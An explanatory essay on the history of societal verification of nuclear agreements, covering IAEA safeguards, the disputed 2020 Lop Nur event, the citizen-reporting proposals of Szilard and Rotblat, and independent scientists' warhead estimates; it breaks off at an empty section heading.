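# Societal verification and the civilian nuclear monitoring community

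## How nuclear agreements are checked and where citizens come in

Societal verification is the idea that citizens, as well as governments and international inspectors, should help check whether states keep their nuclear commitments. Leo Szilard, a physicist who had worked on the first atomic bombs, set out an early version in 1946. Today a loose community of research centres, bloggers and satellite-image analysts, most of them in the United States and Western Europe, studies nuclear programmes from outside government and publishes its findings. People in the field disagree about the purpose of this work, and their disagreement is hard to follow without knowing how the official checks work and where they have failed.

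### Two routes to a bomb

A nuclear weapon needs either highly enriched uranium or plutonium. Natural uranium contains only about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, the isotope that can sustain a chain reaction. Enrichment plants raise that share, now usually by spinning uranium hexafluoride gas in long chains of centrifuges. Most power reactors use uranium enriched to 3 to 5 per cent, while weapons designers want around 90 per cent. Plutonium, which hardly occurs in nature, forms inside a reactor when the more common isotope, uranium-238, absorbs neutrons. A reprocessing plant then dissolves the used fuel and separates the plutonium chemically. Heavy-water reactors are well suited to producing plutonium, so a plant that makes heavy water can be an early sign of plutonium production.

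Some nuclear facilities are easy to see from above. A reactor takes years to build and has to shed heat into a river, the sea or the air, and a reprocessing plant needs massive shielding. A centrifuge plant is harder to spot because it can fit into a plain industrial hall or under a mountain. In *Verification Lessons Learnt from Strategic Arms Reductions* (2014), Edward Ifft, who had helped negotiate several of the American treaties with Moscow, expected centrifuge plants to be difficult to detect, laser enrichment to be even easier to hide, and warheads to be among the hardest objects to find.

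Even a good satellite image of the right place leaves many questions unanswered. In February 2026 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear inspectorate, told Iran that commercial satellite images showed regular traffic at the entrance to a tunnel complex in Isfahan where Iran had stored enriched uranium. The images could not show what the vehicles carried, and the agency asked to inspect the complex.

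### Monitoring, verification and compliance

Monitoring means gathering facts that bear on whether a state is keeping an agreement. Compliance means keeping the agreement. Verification means judging from those facts whether the state has complied, which is both a political and a technical act. Ifft distinguishes monitoring from verification but then uses the two words interchangeably, as many writers do. He also divides the task into three questions: whether anyone can detect illegal activity, who decides that it is illegal, and what the response should be. He thinks only the first is mainly technical. *Redefining Societal Verification* (2014), from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit organisation in Washington, more bluntly calls verification and compliance policy judgments that states make.

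Such judgments can diverge widely, as they did over a faint seismic signal on 22 June 2020 from the region of Lop Nur, China's nuclear test site. In February 2026 the United States accused China of setting off a nuclear explosion there. A State Department official, quoted in OPB's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (2026), saw "very little possibility" that it was anything but an explosion. China called the charge groundless and a pretext for American testing (Liang, *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*, 2026). The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO), which runs a worldwide network of sensors, had recorded two very small events twelve seconds apart. Both were far below the 500 tonnes of TNT equivalent at which its network can identify a nuclear test, and the CTBTO (2026) would not name a cause. Norway's seismological foundation,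 NORSAR, found that the wave pattern fits an explosion but also some earthquakes, and would neither confirm nor refute the charge.

Part of the gap may be due to intelligence that Washington has not published, but people working from the public record also disagree. Rombach (2026), in *China's Secret Nuclear Tests*, interprets the second event as the collapse of a cavern that China had used to muffle the blast, a technique called decoupling. Decoupling in rock might cut the apparent yield by a factor of 20 to 40, so the State Department's estimate of 10 tonnes would become a real yield of 200 to 400 tonnes, more than the experiments permitted by the treaty would produce. This higher estimate depends on assuming that the cavern existed. The CTBTO's coordinates also put the two events roughly 60 kilometres apart, which fits a single cavern badly unless the location errors are large, as they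 may well be for events this small.

Private analysts also looked for signs of the alleged test. In *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, Rodgers and Bermudez compared commercial images of one tunnel area from March 2020 and from three days after the signal. They saw no significant change, but pointed out that a test could have taken place elsewhere on the site or left no visible mark. If the sensors had detected nothing, that would have proved little either, because an event can lie below the detection threshold, the data centre can miss it, or nothing may have happened, as Kitov (2026) notes in *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*.

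Rombach acknowledges that the evidence is inconclusive but still advises Germany to seriously consider that China broke the norm. NORSAR, working from much the same signal, does not go that far. They disagree about how much doubt to accept before drawing a political conclusion, and a better seismometer would reduce that disagreement but not end it.

The word "verifiable" is vague enough to be abused, too. *The politics of verification*, a 1985 chapter from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), treats "adequate" verification as a subjective standard that is central to the problem. Its example is the Reagan administration's claim that nobody could verify a ban on anti-satellite weapons. Other analysts thought such a ban highly verifiable, and one study concluded that many of the officials opposed any ban.

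### What governments watch with

States check one another mainly with national technical means, which are the satellites, seismic stations and other sensors that a government uses to observe other states. The American–Soviet treaties on strategic arms, SALT and START, explicitly recognise these means. Parties to such treaties can promise not to interfere with each other's satellites, not to conceal certain things, to display weapons in the open on request, and not to encrypt the signals that a missile sends during a test flight. This works well for missile silos and bombers because they are large and each side declares how many it has. New START, the last of these treaties, added up to eighteen inspections a year on each side before it expired in early 2026.

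Governments still invest in detection sensors. On 30 September 2026, the United States set off an underground chemical explosion to improve its detection of small nuclear blasts, according to The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear blast* (2026). Rombach points out that national systems are often more capable than the CTBTO's. Other countries and the public therefore have to trust much of what they are told by the few governments that own the best instruments and choose what to release.

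One agency can use data as evidence of compliance while another uses the same data to aim missiles. The SIPRI chapter gives President Eisenhower's 1955 "Open Skies" proposal as the classic case. Reconnaissance flights over the United States and the Soviet Union would have eased Washington's real fear of surprise attack, but they would also have given American bomber planners target data they lacked. The Soviet Union refused. Critics now raise a related suspicion about private analysts with satellite images.

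### What inspectors check

The IAEA checks that nuclear material does not go into weapons through inspections, measurements and analysis, together called safeguards. Most states accept safeguards under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in which all but five members give up nuclear arms. By the IAEA's count, 191 states had safeguards agreements in force in mid-2025.

The standard agreement works rather like an audit. A state declares its nuclear material and facilities, submits accounts and building designs, and lets inspectors compare them with what is on the site. The agency counts and measures the material and seals containers to show whether anyone has opened them. The results for declared material can be very exact. IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), a report on Iran, estimates that the country held 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched up to 60 per cent on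 13 June 2025, of which inspectors had verified 432.9.

Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined in nine days later. Iran has not let inspectors back into the bombed facilities since, and in the quarter before November 2026 they inspected only the undamaged power plant at Bushehr, according to Murphy (2026) in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*. A country's declaration of a nuclear site is of little use if inspectors cannot visit it. Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on 12 June 2025, and inspectors planned to visit it the next day. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) still does not know exactly where the plant is, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

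To look for material that a state has *not* declared, the IAEA relies largely on the Additional Protocol, a further agreement that gives it more information and lets it visit more kinds of places. On such visits in 2019 and 2020, inspectors found particles of man-made uranium at three locations that Iran had never declared, and the IAEA spent years asking for an explanation. Iran stopped applying the protocol in February 2021.

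Where a state applies the Additional Protocol, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) can in time reach the "broader conclusion" that *all* the country's nuclear material remained in peaceful use. It had done so for 75 states in its report for 2025 and was still working towards it for another 63, according to the EU (2026). For a state without that conclusion, the agency can at most give assurance about declared material. To look further, it continually reviews everything it knows about each country, including some public information, in a process called state evaluation.

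Governments formally decide whether a state has complied with a nuclear agreement. On 12 June 2025, the IAEA's 35-state Board of Governors voted to find Iran in non-compliance with its safeguards agreement, using facts that inspectors had supplied.

### What Iraq taught, twice

Iraq had joined the NPT, and the IAEA was inspecting what Iraq declared. After the 1991 Gulf War, UN and IAEA inspectors gained almost unlimited access to the country and found an undeclared nuclear programme that had been going on for years. Al-Sayed, Glaser and Mian explain in *Societal Verification of Nuclear Disarmament in the 21st Century* (2023) that most of it lay outside the scope of ordinary safeguards. Inspectors who check only declared activities can miss such a programme even if they make no mistakes.

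National technical means had not closed the gap. Ifft considers the record of verification good on the whole, but lists the failure to detect Iraq's weapons programmes among the exceptions. He argues that inspectors found the nuclear work basically because the war had opened the sites to them, and he does not expect a negotiated treaty ever to grant such access. States responded to the discovery with the Additional Protocol. Others also concluded that a secret programme employs people who know about it. Ifft's own examples offer some support for looking beyond official monitoring. A dissident group exposed Iran's undeclared enrichment, and the Soviet Union's illegal production of anthrax came to light after a leak killed people living nearby. But an Iraqi engineer under Saddam Hussein might not have survived reporting anything.

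The United States and Britain made the opposite error in 2003, when they went to war over Iraqi weapons that did not exist. Inspectors had searched Iraq with unlimited access, but it still took a long time to convince people that the country had none of its large Scud missiles left. This was the formative case for many private analysts. Al-Sayed, Glaser and Mian attribute part of the growth of outside analysis to the distrust of governments that followed.

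The same country therefore provides two different arguments for involving outsiders. The 1991 case supports having more people watch the suspected state, and the 2003 case supports having more people scrutinize the accuser. One group of people may not be able to do both jobs well.

### The outsiders

A handful of organisations do much of the work or shaped how others do it.

- The Federation of American Scientists, which veterans of the wartime bomb project founded, pioneered the public use of declassified and commercial satellite images in the 1990s.
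- The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, compiled the *Nuclear Weapons Databook* series from 1984, with independent figures on the arsenals of the nuclear powers.
- The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (CNS), founded in Monterey, California, combines research with the training of new analysts.
- The Institute for Science and International Security in Washington (the Institute, from here on) has the initials ISIS and no connection with the Islamic State group.
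- 38 North, a website now run by the Stimson Center in Washington, publishes analysis of North Korea.
- Arms Control Wonk is a blog on which specialists discuss new evidence in public.
- The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, published the study of Lop Nur by Rodgers and Bermudez.
- Princeton University's Program on Science and Global Security does technical work on disarmament and has also questioned the politics of outside monitoring.

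NTI belongs on the list too, though its project on societal verification was a partnership with senior officials from four governments.

### What is it all for?

The oldest proposal for involving citizens is that treaties should require people to report their own state's violations and protect them when they do. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist who had worked on the Manhattan Project, introduced the term "societal verification" for such a system in 1992.

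Others see scientists as a check on governments. In their view, officials exaggerate threats and hide their own arsenals, so a public that wants to challenge them needs experts who can do the calculations without a security clearance. The *Databook* series came out of this tradition, which the 2003 Iraq War strengthened.

Cheap satellite images and the internet encouraged the bolder claim that the public can act as an independent monitor. An analyst can buy an image, post it, and let others with relevant knowledge correct the interpretation, without waiting for a treaty or an official request.

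NTI's approach was almost the opposite of Rotblat's. It redefined societal verification as a process in which states and international organisations use information produced by individuals or expert communities, and it ruled out tasking citizens with becoming whistleblowers or "amateur spies". Under this definition, public data helps officials, but the officials still make the judgment.

Sceptics argue that independent monitoring extends the power of states that are already powerful. Al-Sayed, Glaser and Mian describe a cycle in which a government worries about an adversary, analysts buy images of that adversary's sites, the press reports the findings, and politicians call for an investigation, which raises new questions and leads the analysts to buy more images. Even if everyone involved is honest, attention can fall mostly on countries that the United States and its allies already suspect.

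Some of these views are compatible. A research centre can check its own government at one time and help it at another, and the effect the sceptics describe may occur whatever the analysts intend. Much of the argument therefore depends on how the community works. NTI's version requires officials to act on outside findings, and it is far from clear how often they do. Analysts can't provide much of a check on governments if they depend on intelligence agencies for their leads. Funding raises a similar doubt, because images and staff are expensive and somebody has to pay for them. So do careers, if the people who judge official claims trained with officials or hope to work with them. Standards are also a concern, because a blogger's mistake can spread as fast as a sound finding, and no inspectorate is responsible for it. It is also unclear whether any of this would carry over to agreements on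 artificial intelligence, where the forbidden act might be a computation inside an ordinary-looking data centre.

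## The view that citizens should have a legal duty to report violations

About six weeks after the bombing of Hiroshima, scientists and other academics met at the University of Chicago to discuss how the world could control atomic energy. Leo Szilard had misgivings about the proposals his working group had drafted the day before, and he told the meeting that "purely mechanical gadgets like inspection" would not be enough (Szilard, 1945). He thought no arrangement would be safe unless scientists and engineers everywhere could report violations with immunity. He wanted a "Bill of Rights" under which any of them could ask for a status outside the jurisdiction of their own government. He accepted that every country would have to revoke its espionage laws as far as they protected scientific and technical secrets. He argued that countries had to take this step all at once, because they would lose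 their nerve and turn back if they tried to do it gradually.

Szilard's 1946 essay, "Can We Avert an Arms Race by an Inspection System?", introduced the idea in print, and other writers worked out the details over the next fifteen years. They disagreed about rewards and punishing people who stayed silent, but all of them wanted to make reporting to an international authority a duty. Joseph Rotblat later called this citizens' reporting.

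### Early designs

Lewis Bohn, who wrote a memorandum on the subject for the RAND Corporation in 1956, called his approach "non-physical inspection". Inspectors would look for people's knowledge of a violation rather than for buildings, materials or seismic waves (Bansak 2012). Bohn wanted every member state to make it a crime to violate the agreement or to keep a violation secret from the control agency. Governments would also have to publicise these laws, and failing to do so would itself count as a major violation.

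Seymour Melman, an industrial engineer at Columbia University, based his case for what he called "inspection by the people" on the number of workers needed to build missiles. In *Inspection for Disarmament*, Melman (1958) estimated that a country would need 200 to 400 large missiles to devastate one of the larger land areas of the earth. Each missile took about 400,000 hours of work, including materials and components, so the whole force would take between 40,000 and 80,000 person-years. A government would need thousands of people from nearly every skilled trade to do that much work, and a single defector could reveal the effort.

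Melman turned to public reporting because his team had found gaps in physical inspection. Aircraft could not find missiles already in well-concealed positions, and no accounting method could reliably establish how many weapons a country had made. He therefore wanted reporting to be an explicit duty, with open communication between inspectors and the public. Inspectors would get airtime and newspaper space to tell people which signs to look for, such as parts machined to unusual tolerances. People would reply by ordinary post, and inspectors would continually mail themselves test letters from all over the country to detect tampering.

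Melman's study also contains the best reasons to doubt his arithmetic. He asked three "evasion teams" to plan ways to get round the inspectors. One team thought the most promising method was to hide existing weapons as disarmament began, and Melman agreed. Hiding a finished warhead takes far fewer people than building one. He also noted that workers in American industry often don't know what the parts they make are for, so thousands may contribute to a secret programme while only a fraction of them know about it.

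The lawyers Grenville Clark and Louis Sohn wrote this duty into a draft of a revised United Nations Charter. Rotblat (1993), in *Societal Verification*, quotes the two central clauses. Anyone with information about a violation would have to report it immediately to a UN Inspection Service, and the General Assembly would regulate rewards for informants and asylum for them and their families. No nation could penalise any person or organisation, directly or indirectly, for supplying such information.

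In Szilard's 1961 story *The Voice of the Dolphins*, which Distributed Proofreaders Canada (2019) reissued as an e-book, Russian scientists at an imaginary conference propose that their government pay $1 million to any citizen who reveals a violation. The government would deposit the money as soon as the international commission accepted the report, and could recover it only by proving the information invalid. An informant who stayed in Russia would visit the commission every six months to show that he had not been arrested or shot, and would collect an instalment each time. Arresting or shooting an informant would be a further violation, also carrying a $1 million reward.

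Szilard meant the proposal seriously, though the story is comic in places. In October 1960 he had raised it with the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, and he came away convinced that Moscow would consider it. He was less sure that the Soviet government could create the conditions in which its citizens would report. *On Disarmament* (Szilard 1961), a paper for the Pugwash meetings of scientists, offered an American version, with a tax-free million dollars from the President's contingency fund. Szilard saw a drawback that the other writers had missed, which was that people would grow tired of looking for hidden bombs if there were none.

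Szilard's remedy was a game in which the American government would appoint small committees to hide real bombs and pay each committee a yearly bonus for as long as its bomb stayed hidden. The international commission would receive a sealed envelope describing each hiding place, mixed with envelopes of blank paper. Citizens would hunt for the bombs and collect rewards. Other countries could open, say, fifty of the remaining envelopes at random to estimate how many bombs were still hidden, and so how long a bomb usually stayed hidden. Szilard argued that a government hiding bombs illegally could do no better than the committees. That is doubtful, since a cheating government could choose its most loyal people and arrest anyone who talked. Still, he was the only one of these writers to propose measuring whether citizens would find anything.

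Szilard also argued that unrestricted reporting had to wait until disarmament was nearly complete. While countries keep some weapons, they have legitimate secrets, such as the position of a mobile missile, and no government would let informants pass those on. As the Cold War intensified later in the 1960s, near-complete disarmament became less likely and the idea went out of fashion. Bansak adds that people who worked on verification turned their attention to reconnaissance satellites instead.

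### Rotblat's argument

Rotblat revived the proposal when the Cold War ended. His 1993 book chapter sets out the case in full, and his 1992 journal article is a modified version of that chapter.

Rotblat wrote that for non-nuclear weapons, a verification system that is 90 to 95 per cent effective is generally acceptable. Technical methods were already good enough to verify nuclear reductions to a few per cent of the arsenals of the time. Ten hidden warheads change little while each side still has several hundred, but they could let a government blackmail the world if nobody else has any. A treaty eliminating nuclear weapons therefore needs near-certain detection, and Rotblat did not expect instruments alone to provide it.

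Citizens might fill the gap because, as Melman argued, a secret programme needs too many specialists to be safe from a leak. In most countries, though, a person who gives military secrets to a foreign body commits a serious crime, possibly treason. Rotblat therefore proposed a treaty clause obliging every party to make reporting violations both a right and a civic duty under its own law. An informant would then be obeying national law. He was surprised that nobody had done this before, since governments would only be backing an agreement they had already made on their citizens' behalf.

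Rotblat wanted organisations of scientists and technologists to keep a register of people with the relevant skills and note when they changed jobs or stopped publishing, so that detection would not depend on chance discoveries by the public. Other warning signs would be a university project with no proper justification, the recruitment of more young engineers than a project's declared purpose required, and bulk purchases of certain equipment. Rotblat thought scientists could do this without appearing to spy on their colleagues. But he was assuming that weapons laboratories such as Livermore in California and Chelyabinsk in Russia had closed or converted to civilian work. Thousands of physicists still work legally at secure sites, so the fact that a physicist has stopped publishing is weak evidence of a violation.

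Rotblat knew that reporting on one's own country feels like betrayal, and a legal right to report is of no use to people who would be ashamed to exercise it. He replied that loyalties have always widened. People are loyal to a family, a profession and a nation at once, and the larger group takes precedence because it offers more security. Nuclear weapons threaten the whole species, so people now need a "loyalty to mankind" as well. He thought scientists already had much of this loyalty because their work crosses borders, but he expected that instilling it in everyone else would take considerable education. His argument depends heavily on people adopting this wider loyalty, and his main evidence that they would was an opinion poll from 1958.

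### What people said they would do

William Evan, a sociologist at Columbia, organised the poll for Melman's study. In March 1958 interviewers asked 3,629 people in six countries three questions. The first was whether they favoured a worldwide organisation that would use regular inspections to make sure no nation made nuclear bombs or missiles. The second was whether, if such an organisation existed, each person should have a duty to report secret attempts to make these weapons. The third was whether they would themselves report someone in their country who they knew was secretly trying to make forbidden weapons.

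| Country | People interviewed | For inspection (%) | For a duty to report (%) | Would report (%) | Yes to all three (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1,610 | 70 | 73 | 80 | 56 |
| Great Britain | 1,000 | 72 | 54 | 50 | 44 |
| France | 287 | 85 | 74 | 63 | 57 |
| West Germany | 282 | 92 | 86 | 73 | 71 |
| India | 250 | 78 | 71 | 63 | 60 |
| Japan | 200 | 91 | 80 | 83 | 72 |

Evan had expected support to fall from one question to the next as the personal sacrifice grew. It did in four of the countries, but in the United States it rose. Americans who opposed inspection often said that the Russians couldn't be trusted, while those who would report tended to say that a citizen should obey the law. This is modest support for creating a duty to report, not just a permission, at least where people regard the law as their own.

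Among scientists and engineers, 84 per cent said they would report a violation, compared with 69 per cent of the other respondents. Rotblat took this as evidence that they were the key group. However, the 84 per cent comes from only 51 people across all six countries. Britain, where only half of respondents said they would report a violation, supplied more than a quarter of the whole sample. If the 51 came mostly from the United States or Japan, some of the gap would reflect where they lived rather than their occupation.

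The poll shows that people in these six countries did not find the idea outlandish or shameful, but it can't show what an insider would do. The last question was about "someone" making weapons, which could mean a criminal gang as easily as the respondent's employer or government, and it mentioned no penalty. Hardly any of the respondents can have had such a secret to tell. The poll also left out the Soviet Union and its allies, because Evan's pollsters could not reach people there. Evan suspected that people held these views weakly because the proposal was new to them, although he expected support to grow once the law required reporting. Melman thought that if only half of those in favour acted on their view, they would still be a massive obstacle to cheating. That's true, but the poll doesn't show whether half of them would do so or a far smaller share.

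### How few informants are enough

The proposal could work even if fewer than one insider in a hundred reported. Suppose a secret programme has 500 insiders, each of whom independently reports with the same probability *p*. (The numbers here are invented for illustration.) The chance of at least one report is $1-(1-p)^{500}$. If *p* is 0.5 per cent, or one in 200, that chance is about 92 per cent. If *p* is 0.05 per cent, or one in 2,000, it drops to about 22 per cent. The argument therefore depends on which of these rates is closer to the truth, and no survey can distinguish between them.

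Compartmentalised work similarly lowers the chance of a report. If each person's probability of reporting is the higher 0.5 per cent, but only 50 of the 500 understand what they are working on, the chance of at least one report is again about 22 per cent.

The assumption of independence is harder to defend than either number. Insiders live under the same police and read about the same arrests, so whatever silences one of them is likely to silence the rest. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that the government has frightened everyone into silence, and that otherwise each insider has a 1 per cent chance of reporting. The average is still 0.5 per cent per person, but the chance of at least one report falls from 92 per cent to about 50. Even 5,000 insiders could not raise it above 50. If the chance that everyone has been silenced is 90 per cent, the limit is 10 per cent. Melman's intuition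 that a large workforce makes secrecy hopeless is most plausible in countries where people aren't afraid of the state.

### Dictatorships, hoaxes and sovereignty

Melman admitted that inspectors in the Soviet sphere might have to do almost everything themselves, although their presence might in time encourage people to come forward. Rotblat was more hopeful, and used Saddam Hussein's Iraq as his test case. He argued that once most of the world had signed the treaty, Iraq would have to join or refuse. If it refused, other states would take this as a declaration that it wanted the bomb and respond with sanctions and import controls. If it joined, it would have to accept monitoring offices on its territory where citizens could report violations, and a few genuine reports would be enough to start an investigation.

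The second branch is the weak point, because a dictator can sign the treaty, pass the law, let the offices open and have the police watch the doors. A duty to report would do little good there either, since the only prosecutor who could punish silence works for the government that is cheating. Szilard's six-monthly check on informants was at least designed for this danger, and Rotblat's chapter has nothing as concrete. The wider record on protecting informants is also poor. Bryan Lee, in WMD Junction's *Revisiting The Promise of Societal Verification in the Age of Social Media*, points out that most states have failed to pass or enforce even basic laws for corporate whistleblowers, and blames this for the idea's lack of progress.

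Hoaxes worried Rotblat more. A flood of false reports could swamp the authority or even cause an international crisis, and a government planning to cheat might start one on purpose. If a treaty covered four billion adults and one in a million sent in a false report each year, the authority would have about eleven to investigate every day. Rotblat proposed to ignore anonymous reports, check each informant's good faith before acting, and perhaps punish deliberate lies. He also doubted that cash rewards were wise, because they might encourage people to invent violations. These filters are sensible in a free country, but in a police state they weaken his reply on dictatorships, because an engineer in Baghdad would have to give a name before the authority would consider the report. Rotblat did say the problem needed more study.

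He argued unapologetically that every treaty gives up some sovereignty, and that absolute sovereignty was incompatible with world security anyway. As an example of the trend towards limiting sovereignty, he cited the British Parliament's acceptance that European Community law took precedence over its own. Britain has since left the European Union, so the trend was less firmly established than it looked in 1993.

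Writers from countries that Rotblat's scheme would need have also objected that many citizens might not want to report violations. *The potential and pitfalls of societal verification*, by Ibrahim, Rajagopalan and Ibrahim, discusses the idea from Malaysia, India and Egypt. Rajagopalan expects Indian participants to risk being treated as unpatriotic or as a danger to national security, and notes that many people in former colonies regard arms control as an instrument of Western domination. The Egyptian contributor wonders whether campaigns for reporting could lead some people in the Middle East to conceal what they know, given the anger there about Israel's nuclear monopoly. The Malaysian contributor replies to Rotblat that a legal duty alone would not overcome such cynicism. He would start with professionals whose own interests favour reporting, such as precision engineers, who face heavy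 penalties under Malaysia's 2010 export-control law. Loyalty to mankind would grow slowly in these conditions, partly because many people suspect that the governments invoking it are exempting themselves.

### Mordechai Vanunu

Mordechai Vanunu, the best-known nuclear insider to go public, had no treaty clause to protect him. He worked as a technician at Israel's nuclear centre near Dimona until 1985. The next year he gave *The Sunday Times* of London photographs and a detailed account of the secret plutonium work there. Before the newspaper published, Israeli agents lured him to Rome, seized him and took him to Israel. A court tried him behind closed doors and convicted him of treason and espionage. He served 18 years in prison, more than 11 of them in solitary confinement. After his release in 2004, the government barred him from leaving the country.

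Rotblat mentions Vanunu only in passing, in a list of people whom states punished for putting humanity above national law. The list also includes Julius and Ethel Rosenberg, whom the United States executed for conspiring to pass secrets to the Soviet Union. Including them is awkward because his clause depends on a clear distinction between informing an international authority and informing a rival state.

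Vanunu's case supports the claim that one person can be enough. He was a technician, not a senior scientist, and he revealed details of indoor work that no satellite could have seen. The case also suggests that such people are rare, since Dimona had been operating for more than twenty years with a large staff and nobody else is known to have disclosed anything comparable. His punishment must have discouraged the others, and that shared fear undermines the calculation above.

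Rotblat's clause would not have helped Vanunu. Israel has never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so he revealed a secret arsenal but no breach of the treaty, and Israel could also stay out of a treaty containing the clause. Rotblat relied on sanctions to deter governments from staying out, but the UN Security Council imposed none on Israel after the disclosure.

### The clause in the 2017 ban treaty

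Rotblat had suggested testing whether governments would accept his idea by putting the clause into every new treaty. A good opportunity came in 2017, when states negotiated the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. Mian (2019) describes it as the work of states without nuclear weapons, led by countries of the global South and civil society. Despite opposition from the nuclear-armed states, 122 countries agreed on the text. The treaty allows a nuclear-armed state to join before disarming if it accepts a verifiable and time-bound plan to eliminate its weapons. Insiders' reports would matter most during such a plan, when Melman expected cheats to hide what they already had.

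According to *Societal Verification of Nuclear Disarmament in the 21st Century*, a "Rotblat clause" proposed during the negotiations would have established ways for citizens to report violations and protections for those who did. The negotiating states had no warheads to conceal and were probably as receptive to the idea as any states will ever be. They did not agree to it, and the treaty entered into force in 2021 without the clause.

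## The view that independent scientists should check governments' claims

Citizens' reporting needed a treaty clause and insiders brave enough to use it. In the 1980s another group of scientists, most of them American, set out to test their own government's public claims about nuclear weapons, which they could do without either.

The scientists who held this view had the Reagan administration in mind. Von Hippel, Sagdeev and Cochran (2026) recall in *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War nuclear arms race* that it took office in 1981 convinced that the Soviet Union wanted to be able to fight and win a nuclear war. When Mikhail Gorbachev stopped Soviet nuclear tests in August 1985 and invited Washington to do the same, American officials called the offer propaganda and said that nobody could verify it. They also accused the Soviet Union of repeatedly exceeding the limit of 150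 kilotons (the energy of 150,000 tonnes of TNT) that the two countries had set for underground tests in 1974. Ordinary voters had no way to judge whether a halt to testing could be verified or whether the Soviet Union had exceeded the limit.

Governments can choose which of their own experts to believe. Amramina and Pilipenko (2018) describe this in a Russian history, *The Soviet-American Project for Monitoring Underground Nuclear Tests*. American seismologists disagreed about the size of the Soviet tests, so the administration could adopt whichever opinion suited it. The scientists who alleged violations mostly had links to government bodies, and many of the agencies and laboratories that worked on monitoring also wanted testing to continue. In the Soviet Union, censors cut articles about the alleged violations out of Western journals before they reached libraries, even when the articles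 defended the Soviet Union.

The remedy was to have experts who worked for neither government and published their calculations. One was Frank von Hippel, a Princeton physicist. In *Working in the White House On Nuclear Nonproliferation and Arms Control* (1995), he described himself as an "activist policy-physicist" who had spent 20 years as an outsider without a security clearance. As the word "activist" suggests, these scientists were not neutral. Most of them wanted a test ban and smaller arsenals, and their credibility depended on showing how they reached their conclusions.

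### Lawyers, physicists and a Soviet committee

The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) combined technical analysis with lobbying Congress and contact with Soviet scientists. After Reagan announced his plan for space-based missile defences in 1983, a committee of Soviet scientists wrote an open letter asking whether their American colleagues still opposed such defences. The FAS chairman, von Hippel, and its director, the mathematician Jeremy Stone, replied that they did. Visits followed, and in 1987 the two sides set up a joint study group on detecting warheads and verifying their destruction. Von Hippel, Harold Feiveson of Princeton and the physicist Roald Sagdeev, who by then led the Soviet committee, also founded a journal, *Science & Global Security*, where anyone could check the calculations.

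Lawyers founded the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC) in 1970 as an environmental law group, and it took up nuclear weapons later. Thomas Cochran, a physicist, joined in 1973 and spent his first ten years there fighting the Clinch River breeder reactor, a plutonium-fuelled project in Tennessee, until Congress ended its funding. In Columbia University's *Interview with Thomas B. Cochran* (2026), he says that policymakers ignore think-tank papers that don't fit their objectives, but that when a physicist and a lawyer sue the government, officials have to read their argument and answer it. NRDC was never entirely an outsider, because its staff also sat on government advisory committees.

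### Counting the warheads

Cochran wanted to work on nuclear weapons issues once Reagan began expanding the arsenal, but he realised that nobody would listen to an environmentalist about them. To earn credentials, he compiled the *Nuclear Weapons Databook* with William Arkin, a military analyst, and other colleagues. It collected public information about American warheads and the missiles and aircraft that carried them, and made no policy arguments. McGeorge Bundy, who had been President Kennedy's national security adviser, praised the first volume in *The New York Times Book Review*, and more funding followed. Bundy was not an entirely independent reviewer, because he had once been president of the Ford Foundation, which had funded the volume.

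Two volumes on American warhead production and its factories followed in 1987, one on Soviet weapons in 1989, and one on the British, French and Chinese arsenals in 1994.

An arsenal estimate usually starts from the things that are hardest to hide, which are missiles, submarines and bombers. Analysts count each type, multiply by the number of warheads it probably carries, and add an allowance for warheads in reserve:

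$$W = \sum_i L_i\,w_i + R$$

Here $L_i$ is the number of launchers of type $i$, $w_i$ is the average number of warheads on each, and $R$ is the reserve. The launcher counts come from budget documents, testimony to Congress, treaty declarations and photographs. Estimating $w_i$ and $R$ involves more guesswork. A separate estimate of how much plutonium and highly enriched uranium a country has made gives an upper limit for the total.

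Some of the work was closer to detection. Ray Kidder, a physicist at the Livermore weapons laboratory in California, had written a paper on muffling underground explosions, with a graph that he had made less accurate because of classification. Cochran used the graph to work out how many tests the United States had kept secret. For the Soviet volume, Sands, Norris and Cochran (1986) drew up a list of Soviet nuclear explosions since 1949, with the Columbia University seismologist Lynn Sykes as a consultant. They labelled it preliminary and revised it within four months.

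The series continues as the *Nuclear Notebook*, a regular column that FAS staff now write for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. Its recent estimate of 290 warheads for France is easy to reconstruct. In 2015 President Hollande said that France had three sets of 16 submarine-launched missiles and 54 missiles for aircraft. The *Notebook* assumes an average of five warheads per submarine missile and adds about 50 for the aircraft, which gives $3 \times 16 \times 5 + 50 = 290$. An average of four would give 242, and six would give 338, well above the total of 300 that Hollande announced. Glaser (2024), in *Nuclear Arms Control & Verification*, cites the *Notebook*'s worldwide estimate of about 12,500 warheads, including some 5,050 in the United States and 5,580 in Russia. Von Hippel and his co-authors think China's expansion has probably added a few hundred since 2023.

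Governments have occasionally released figures that show how accurate such estimates are. In early 2009 the *Notebook* put the American military stockpile at 5,200 warheads. In 2010 the Pentagon disclosed that the stockpile had contained 5,113 in September 2009. Estimates of Soviet weapons were much less accurate. In 1993 Viktor Mikhailov, Russia's atomic energy minister, said that the Soviet stockpile had peaked at about 45,000 warheads in 1986, roughly 12,000 more than people in the West had generally believed. Outsiders could count Soviet missiles reasonably well, but they knew little about what was in storage. American analysts had far more information about their own country's weapons.

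### Seismometers in Kazakhstan

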